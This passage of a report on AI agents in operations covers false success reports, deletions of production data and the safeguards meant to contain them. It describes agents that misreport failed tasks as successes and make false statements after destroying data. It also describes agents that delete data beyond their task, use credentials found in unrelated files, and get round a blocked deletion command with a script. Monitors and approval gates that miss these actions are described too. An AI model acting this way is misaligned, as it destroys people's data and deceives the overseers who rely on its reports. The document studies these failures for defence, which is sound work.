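
Neither Sethi and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues included tools that worked. Their instructions to declare success or failure may therefore lead agents to reject good data at a rate nobody has measured. In operations, a high false alarm rate would send engineers to investigate systems that are fine.

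### How many reports of success are false

The researchers in those studies made the tools fail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) instead uses existing benchmark runs to count how often agents that had failed at a task said they had completed it.

The first benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent's last message claimed success, for instance by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained none. The share was 45% for the airline, 47% for the shop and 3% for the telephone company. The telephone company's simulated customer could check the result for itself, which may explain the low figure, but Advani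 had only one such example, with 15 cases.

On the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate personal apps such as email and payments, then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani reports a false success rate of 75.8%, meaning that agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs counted. Advani excluded every run that stopped without a status, and also two of the four agent designs because they never recorded "fail", so the rate does not cover all failed runs, let alone all runs. The models were also old, among them GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

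An engineer who receives a report of success needs to know how likely it is to be false. That probability depends on *s*, the agent's success rate, and *f*, the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If the agent also reports all its true successes, the probability is (1 − *s*)*f* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*). On tau2-bench, where agents succeeded 82% of the time, the formula gives about 7%. The two AppWorld designs recorded "success" in 2,014 runs, and about 71% of those records were false, mainly because the agents failed often.

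The formula allows a guess at what would happen in operations. An agent that repairs 60% of incidents, roughly the best rate on Incident-Arena, and reports 45% of its failures as successes would be wrong in 23% of its success reports. If it repaired 95% of incidents, the figure would be 2.3%. These numbers are only illustrations, because the 45% comes from airline customers. They do show why a more capable agent produces more trustworthy success reports even if it is no more honest about its failures. However, its remaining false reports are rare enough for a busy engineer to stop looking for them.

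On tau2-bench, the share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that the Qwen model tended to reason that an action must have worked, without checking the system. Kraishan also found that reasoning models detected fewer faults than their counterparts without reasoning training, by 9.3 points. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same model worked, whereas Kraishan compared models with different training. Written reasoning may well help an agent that uses it to question its data, but choosing a reasoning model doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it that way.

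These counts do not show that agents intend to mislead anyone. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses "unfaithful" rather than "deceptive" for a report that claims more than the agent did, because one can observe the mismatch but not the intention behind it.

### Why a second model often misses them

One safeguard is to have another model read the record of the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, with five sets of instructions, and scored them on the probability that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task.

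Confident closing messages swayed the judges. An agent that writes "your refund has been processed" appears more successful than one that writes "I'm unable to process this refund." Three of the judges rated runs with confident language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness on a scale from zero to one, regardless of the outcome. They therefore found honest failures more suspicious than false successes, although an engineer needs no help to spot a failure that the agent admits.

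Deleting the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so its wording cannot fully explain the low scores. On AppWorld the judges had no closing messages and still scored at most 0.54. They seemed to treat a long series of calls as a sign of completion, even when the agent had only read data.

A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words and word pairs in earlier runs, scored 0.83 on tau2-bench. If a company used it to select 10% of runs for human review, it would miss 28% of the false successes, compared with 87% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. Its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or vice versa, so a company would first have to label examples from its own systems. The classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but there it only had to separate false successes from failures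 that the agent had reported.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the judges, and newer models may do better. But a more capable judge that reads only the record still lacks the deciding evidence, which is the state of the system. The first version of the RetryRealistic monitor had the same problem. When Kaynar and colleagues gave models the correct answer to compare with, two of the models agreed on 94% of grades.

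### Damage over repeated edits

A company that delegates operations will often let agents edit the same files repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft tested how 20 successive edits affect a document. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, music notation and programming.

The method pairs each editing instruction with its opposite, so it can test a model without a correct answer for each edit. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files in date order in a fresh session. A perfect model would return the original ledger. A program compares the content before and after the two edits, ignoring differences in format, and the model then goes through another pair of edits.

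After ten such round trips, the 19 models had lost or corrupted half of the content on average. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost 25%.

Most round trips left the document almost intact, and about 80% of the total loss came from the few that lost at least a tenth of the score. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a loss that large occurred in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs, and had occurred by the tenth in 38%. Someone who carefully checked the first few edits and found them perfect would therefore learn little about the later ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a checker might notice because the file gets shorter, while the strongest models mostly altered content and left it in place.

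Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of six points.

These findings attracted enough attention that the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It measures how well content survives, not whether the agents completed their tasks or satisfied users. Their tools were simple, and they point out that production systems can add verification steps and specialised software. They put the loss of content at 19% to 34% for strong models, and at under 1% for Python.

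The Python result is mildly encouraging for operations because configuration files are more like code than like recipes or fiction. A team that keeps them in a repository can also restore an old version. Runbooks, inventories and other documents that engineers rely on in an emergency may not have that protection.

### What the laboratory rates cannot settle

Nearly all of these percentages give the chance of a false report once a tool has returned bad data or an agent has failed. Calculating a rate for production would also require knowing how often those failures happen there. If one task in 100 involved partial data and agents fabricated in 38% of those cases, about four tasks in 1,000 would end in a wrong answer. If one task in ten involved partial data, 38 in 1,000 would. None of these studies measured how often live tools return partial data.

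The differences between conditions probably apply to other systems better than the measured rates do. Kaynar et al., Kraishan, and Sethi et al. used different models, tools and tasks, and all found that agents handle an explicit error far better than a plausible wrong value. A company can use that finding without knowing its own error rate, for example by making its tools return an error when a result is incomplete.

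An organization cannot measure its rate of silent errors from its own records, because they list a silent error as a success until somebody finds it. If the number of known errors falls, agents may be making fewer mistakes or people may be finding fewer of them. As Kraishan points out, a dashboard that counts error messages misses the same failures that agents miss. Public cases have the same bias because they include only errors that someone discovered, such as the false statements a Replit agent made after deleting a database in 2025 and the misreporting that users themselves describe.

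A company could plant faults and count how many the agent reports. Engineers already introduce controlled failures into live services to find weaknesses, but the results apply only to the kinds of fault they think to plant. The company could also inspect the state of the system after each of a random sample of runs that everyone considers successful. This takes many inspections when errors are rare. If inspectors find no errors in 300 such runs, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, and the count would still exclude errors that the inspectors also cannot see.

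## Destructive actions and the limits that contain them

Deletions by agents have left a better public record than silent errors, because a company usually notices within minutes that its database is gone but may take months to discover a wrong total. In the four best-known cases, from July 2025 to April 2026, the people involved have said enough, in public or to reporters, to show roughly what the agent was doing, what it destroyed and which permission allowed it to.

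### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's platform, where an agent builds applications from users' descriptions. Fortune reported that the agent deleted his project's live database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to keep production unchanged. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing and had run commands without authorisation.

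The freeze was evidently an instruction that did not change the agent's permissions. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. The missing barrier was a separate production database that the agent had no credentials to access.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data himself, but if he had believed the agent, the data would have been lost permanently.

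Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, improve its rollback system and add a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss a project but not change it. Replit first released the separation in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

### Amazon, December 2025

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 *Financial Times* report on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that such tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them,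 and that the changes did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

In its public reply, Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

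The argument has some force, because an engineer with that role could have typed the same commands, and one incident cannot show that agents are more dangerous than people. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, though it published no figures. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. In its statements, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose the deletion, and it calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length.

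Employees also told the newspaper about a second outage, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Elsewhere it said only that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an effect on an internal service.

Neither side mentions lost data. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training. Those measures fit both accounts, because a reviewer can catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's.

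### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online school DataTalks.Club, recounts his own case hour by hour in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). The case centers on Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file and treats anything missing from that file as nonexistent.

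On 26 February, Grigorev asked the agent Claude Code to set up a second website inside the course platform's existing network, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it. He had recently changed laptops and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls expecting five or six new resources, but the plan listed a hundred. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it was already creating them when he stopped it.

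Grigorev told the agent to remove the duplicates and leave production alone. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the new state file with the old one, which listed the production system. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, because that would be simpler than removing the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev had not noticed that the file had changed, so he thought this made sense and let the agent go ahead.

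The command deleted the course platform's database, network and load balancers, along with two and a half years of homework and projects. The nightly snapshots were deleted too, because AWS removes a managed database's automatic backups along with the database. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. The faster support adds about 10% to his cloud bill.

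Grigorev blames himself, not the agent, because he approved the command. He has since added three barriers that were missing: a setting that protects the database from deletion, a backup stored elsewhere, and separate state files for the two projects. Immediately after the incident, he stopped letting agents run Terraform, and he now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

### PocketOS, April 2026

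PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

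The AI agent needed a token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request, which Crane says took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but his customers had no record of their bookings. He spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

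Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the past few months of data, and the OECD's public list of AI incidents records significant data loss in its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. In a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab states in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS is running again with all its data.

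The database came back after about three days, and Railway said it was complete. In the message confirming the recovery, Crane did not say whether anything was missing. PocketOS had to work from old data over the weekend, and neither account covers how it merged the recovered database with the bookings it had rebuilt in the meantime.

Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours before erasing them, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. It has since added the same delay to the API, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to make clearer how much access each token gives.

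### Later reports and what the counts leave out

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

A Swedish case from October 2026 is harder to classify because accounts of the cause conflict. The broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* ("AI agent deleted the edited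 season of the Swedish reality show The Challenge") reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing of an AI agent, then denied that an agent had acted independently, and finally said its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI".

TV4 has kept the details of that investigation private, and Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* treats AI's role as disputed. Human error could also mean that somebody gave an agent a bad instruction. TV4 does confirm that Mastiff's backup failed and the raw footage survived, so the case is better evidence about backups than about agents.

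Cyera, which sells data security software, tried to count such incidents in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026). According to RIAMO's summary, *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* ("AI agents harmed companies in 188 cases without hacking"), Cyera's researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies and 137 involved real damage, which in 65 cases came from deleted data. The agent almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands.

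Nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out on live systems over the same period, so these counts cannot give a failure rate or show whether agents are getting safer. They also overrepresent dramatic cases. News outlets cover a database deleted in nine seconds, or the 48,000 files that Claude Code allegedly deleted in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*), but rarely a wrong figure in a monthly report, even if it does more damage. Lists can also keep early accounts of an incident without adding later developments. For example, the OECD's entry on PocketOS leaves out the recovery, which the AI Incident Database mentions.

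### Beyond the request, or wrong about the effect

Some agents in these cases took actions nobody had asked for, while others did roughly what the user wanted but were wrong about what the action would affect.

| Case | Went beyond the request | Misjudged the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, the freeze ruled out any change | Unknown |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Unknown | Unknown |
| DataTalks.Club | No, Grigorev accepted the command | Yes, the state file now listed production |
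| PocketOS | Yes, nobody had asked for a deletion | Probably, the agent took the volume to be part of staging |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Unknown | Yes, it took production for a test environment |

The "probably" for PocketOS is based on the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason afterward whether or not that reason led to the action.

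The distinction matters for choosing a safeguard. A person reviewing a proposed deletion can easily refuse one that nobody asked for, but if the agent is wrong about what a command will delete, the person may well be wrong too. Even Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, saw nothing odd about the destroy command.

Instructions to the agent do little to prevent either mistake. Crane had written safety rules for the project, and Cursor's own rules barred the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A limit built into the system, by contrast, blocks or delays the request regardless of why the agent made it.

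### Narrow credentials

A narrow credential works only in one project or environment, allows only certain operations, or expires soon. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project. It also has a sign-in for outside applications, where the user grants specific permissions.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was as powerful as an administrator's. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that customers could not easily tell which one to pick and that the easiest option gave them too much access. As he describes them, workspace and project tokens limit where a request can act but not which operations it can perform. A token restricted to staging would have protected PocketOS's production volume, but a production token created for managing domain names could apparently still have deleted it.

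Giving an agent narrow credentials doesn't limit it if it can also reach broader ones. PocketOS's agent was working in staging but got access to production from a token in a file it happened to read, so its access was limited only by the most powerful token on the machine. Railway's newer connection for agents avoids stored tokens. The user signs in through a browser and chooses the projects, and the agent gets a token that soon expires. The connection also gives the agent a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is too strong because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool.

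Blocking individual commands is a poor substitute for limiting permissions. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen in which someone blocked `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files without asking for confirmation, and OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a Python program to delete them instead. The story is second-hand but plausible, because an agent with one command blocked still has permission to delete files.

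### Separate powers to read and write

Most of an agent's tool calls only read the system's state, so a designer can assign them to a component that cannot change anything. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built this way. Its Observer plans the investigation but cannot run commands. It sends questions to the Probe, which can only read the system's state, and sends repairs to the Executor, which can change the system only with commands on an approved list. Before acting, the Executor can have the Probe recheck the current state. A fourth component, the Compressor, condenses the output, and the Observer receives only the condensed version.

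AOI solved 66.3% of the 86 tasks in the AIOpsLab benchmark in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. An agent can evidently work well when separate components handle reading and writing. But production rarely allows five attempts at a repair. In single attempts on 63 of the tasks, a version with a small, locally run model succeeded 33.7% of the time before training and 42.9% after. These success rates also do not measure how many harmful actions the separation prevented.

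An approved list is also imprecise, since it can allow restarts and forbid deletions but cannot ensure that the agent restarts the right service. Even reading can cause harm. On InfraBench, some agents destroyed evidence just by opening a database, and the PocketOS agent gained the ability to delete by reading a file.

### Staging environments and dry runs

A staging environment protects customers as long as nothing connects it to production. Replit now gives every published application a production database separate from its development database. According to Replit's documentation, however, publishing is designed to apply the agent's structural changes, such as deleted tables or columns, to production as well. If the agent mistakenly deletes a column that is still in use, customers will lose it at the next publication unless somebody notices in time. Developers can preview these changes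 before publishing.

Complete separation takes money and effort. Grigorev had separate databases for development and production, but a single Terraform state file covered both, so one command deleted both. He thinks a team should use separate cloud accounts, so that an agent working in development has no route to production. Because he works alone, he decided this was too much trouble and put the two websites in separate Terraform projects within one account.

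A dry run, such as `terraform plan`, lists what a command would do without doing it. Grigorev had a clear warning when the plan listed a hundred new resources, but the agent began creating them before he had worked out why they were listed. Later that evening, a dry run of the destroy command would have listed the course database, because the state file by then contained it. A dry run can also be wrong if its information is out of date, as it was for the first plan.

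Railway similarly collects changes in a list and applies them only when the user deploys them. Abdelwahab says that the company's own agent puts every destructive operation through this step. In May 2026, danniel-porto complained on Railway's forum that the agent had erased a production volume (*The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect. Another customer, johanstivenrengifo, wrote that the agent had deleted a database and its disk when asked to analyse a connection error (*Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*). That thread has no public reply, so it is unclear whether the review step failed or the customer approved the deletion.

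The agent at PocketOS bypassed the dashboard's safeguard by sending its request directly to the API. Such safeguards help people who use the dashboard, but agents often don't use it.

### Delayed deletion and isolated backups

Delayed deletion hides data immediately and erases it later. Railway's 48-hour delay is long enough when the missing database takes a website down, but it might not cover a weekend. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on Friday afternoon, the data will be gone by the time anyone returns on Monday.

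Grigorev enabled deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. A protected resource cannot be deleted until somebody turns the setting off. He notes that people can still turn it off from the command line, so an agent with administrator credentials could too.

Neither measure covers deletions inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after the command wiped out an active business's tables. docrocket-mad did not say whether an agent had run it, but had read Abdelwahab's article and hoped Railway could recover the data as it had for PocketOS. Railway replied that its safeguards had worked for PocketOS because the agent deleted the whole volume. Here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, which Railway could not reverse without backups that the customer had set up.

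A backup helps only if the same mistake cannot destroy it. Grigorev now exports copies to storage that is not connected to the database or Terraform and that keeps earlier versions of deleted files. He also tests his backups every night. AWS makes the usual backup at 2 a.m., and an hour later a script builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second script runs a simple query, such as counting the rows in a table, then stops the new database and keeps it as a spare until the next night.

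This test would catch a backup that does not load. It would miss an empty table, for which the query returns a count of zero, unless the script compares the count with an expected number. Even with that comparison, it would miss a table that has the right number of rows but the wrong values.

### Gradual rollout and automatic rollback

A deletion happens all at once, but when a change applies to thousands of similar machines, engineers can limit how many a mistake reaches. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system of agents that repairs routers, switches and other network devices at a major cloud provider. Malik works on networking for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

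Before each repair, the system estimates which services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong. It also checks whether the network can do without the device for a while, and whether other work in progress could make matters worse. If the possible damage exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the repair and calls a person. The system also limits how many devices agents can change at once and how often they can act.

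The system then saves the device's configuration, makes the change and runs health checks. It keeps monitoring for a fixed "bake-in period", and if a check fails, it automatically restores the saved configuration. Agents that fail too often on one type of incident drop to a lower level of autonomy for that type, and a general rise in failures can restrict them to giving advice.

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types and makes unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. According to Malik, no action exceeded its predicted blast radius, and every automatic rollback finished in time. Malik helped build the system, and provides neither the number of incidents nor an independent check of these claims. The number matters because a system could complete 300 actions without a failure and still have a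 failure rate of 1%.

STRATUS, which repaired the most problems on SREGym, uses rollback between repair attempts. Yang and colleagues say it is unsafe because it ties reasoning too closely to execution, but they make this criticism in a single sentence about a competing system. The more certain weakness is that rollback can restore only what somebody has saved.

Automatic rollback also depends on choosing the right checks and watching them long enough. If a new release leaks memory and takes six hours to slow down, a one-hour bake-in period will end before the slowdown appears.

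### Why rollback fails against silent errors

A silent error does not trigger an automatic rollback. The bake-in period ends, the system records a success, and nobody has a reason to look again until much later, when the last good copy may have expired. DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy* advertises a service that can restore a database to any moment within a retention period, which is 24 hours for free users. Grigorev's nightly procedure keeps only one restored copy, so an error that is two days old will already be in it. In the earlier example, the shop's archives were empty for three weeks, so a policy of keeping 14 archives would have left only empty ones.

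Suppose a company takes a week on average to discover a silent error, with the same chance of discovery each day. By a rough calculation, a 48-hour retention window would then still contain a good copy about 25% of the time, and a 30-day window about 99% of the time. If discovery takes three weeks on average, the figures fall to 9% and 76%. These averages are assumptions, because nobody has measured how long companies take to discover agents' silent errors.

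Even when a good copy survives, restoring it discards all the correct work done since. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent a weekend with a working database that lacked three months of bookings. A company that discovers a silent error after three months can either restore the old copy and lose the bookings made since, or keep the current database and correct the wrong values one by one. Correcting the values requires a log of every change the agent made, which Malik's system keeps, and somebody who can tell which changes were wrong.

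## Approving actions before they run

Rollback cannot repair every mistake, so companies also try to stop wrong actions before they run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives two more reasons to judge actions while the agent is still working: people who review only the finished output miss many of its errors, and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance.

### Prompts, plans and classifier gates

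In the checkout incident, the engineer could approve the repair through permission prompts, one command at a time.

The engineer could also approve a plan. The agent investigates first and then proposes the whole repair, such as rolling back the release on three machines, watching response times for ten minutes, and then rolling back the rest. If the engineer agrees, the agent carries out the steps.

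Or the company could use a classifier gate, a second model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. The agent contacts the engineer only if the gate keeps blocking it and it can't find another way to proceed.

A plan makes it easier for a reviewer to see that the agent is about to repair the wrong service. An approval prompt shows the exact command, so the reviewer can also catch errors that the plan would not contain, such as a mistyped version number. Neither necessarily shows what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt was uninformative. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

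### Why people stop reading prompts

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 essay about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people are bad at watching for rare events, and that operators who no longer run the process gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

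Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for a signal that seldom comes. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Within about half an hour, they were missing noticeably more of the double steps.

Nearly all permission prompts are for harmless actions, and approving one lets the work continue, so people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is usually called approval fatigue.

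Some developers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully before approving them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

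Most respondents (76.6%) also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The seven types included destructive commands and changes to production configurations. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same.

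Developers who knew of risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more such approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits and can't show what caused them. Heavy users of agents may hear of more incidents and also face more prompts, although the gap between developers who knew of a problem and those who didn't remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

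A diff is a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after a change, which gives developers something specific to check. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve production changes or destructive commands without reading them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue would do to a system that refers risky actions to a person. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first *C* requests and then becomes less reliable. After *ℓ* requests, the chance of catching one is

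*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th request, but only one in five from the 65th onward. Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult actions. When the system referred all of them to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred only the 64% it rated riskiest, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions ran without review.

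Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that extra prompts can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes, which is far from what Anthropic found when it tested people.

### What users approve and reject

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The company concludes that many people approve prompts by reflex.

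The 97% is weak evidence for that on its own. If ten requests in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful person would still approve 99% of them. The comparison with plans is more informative. Someone who rejects a plan has probably read it, but may just want a different design. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Anthropic reports no test with dangerous steps planted in plans, so we can't tell from the 39% how many such steps people would catch.

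Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. OpenAI found similar rules among users of its agent Codex, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). People at a company that relies on prompts may therefore be approving fewer actions than its policy suggests.

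### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study, and during each session Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

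The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier gate, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gate's block rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue explains only part of this result, since people missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may never have read prompts carefully, and others may have read the command without recognising the danger. The second explanation is plausible because *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that participants in user studies missed small but consequential errors in a detailed display of an agent's steps. The decline over a session may also have occurred because the late group contained more careless people, since testers who approved quickly would have reached their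 50th prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the gate. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the gate missed, or about 5%, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The gate blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

The 13.6% may not apply to engineers running production systems, for several reasons. Anthropic designed the test and sells both the agent and the gate. The testers worked on an artificial project, had no data or customers of their own to lose, and were presumably paid to get through it. An engineer who has had to restore a database might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation.

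The planted commands probably also made the test easier for the gate. A model that compares each action with the user's request can easily reject a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task. When an agent goes too far in practice, its action usually looks like a reasonable step toward the goal. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either side of this test, which matters because a reviewer who refused every action would have caught 100% of the planted commands.

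No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, purchases, personal data and the like. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

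The rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still got the prompts that the rules were supposed to replace. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

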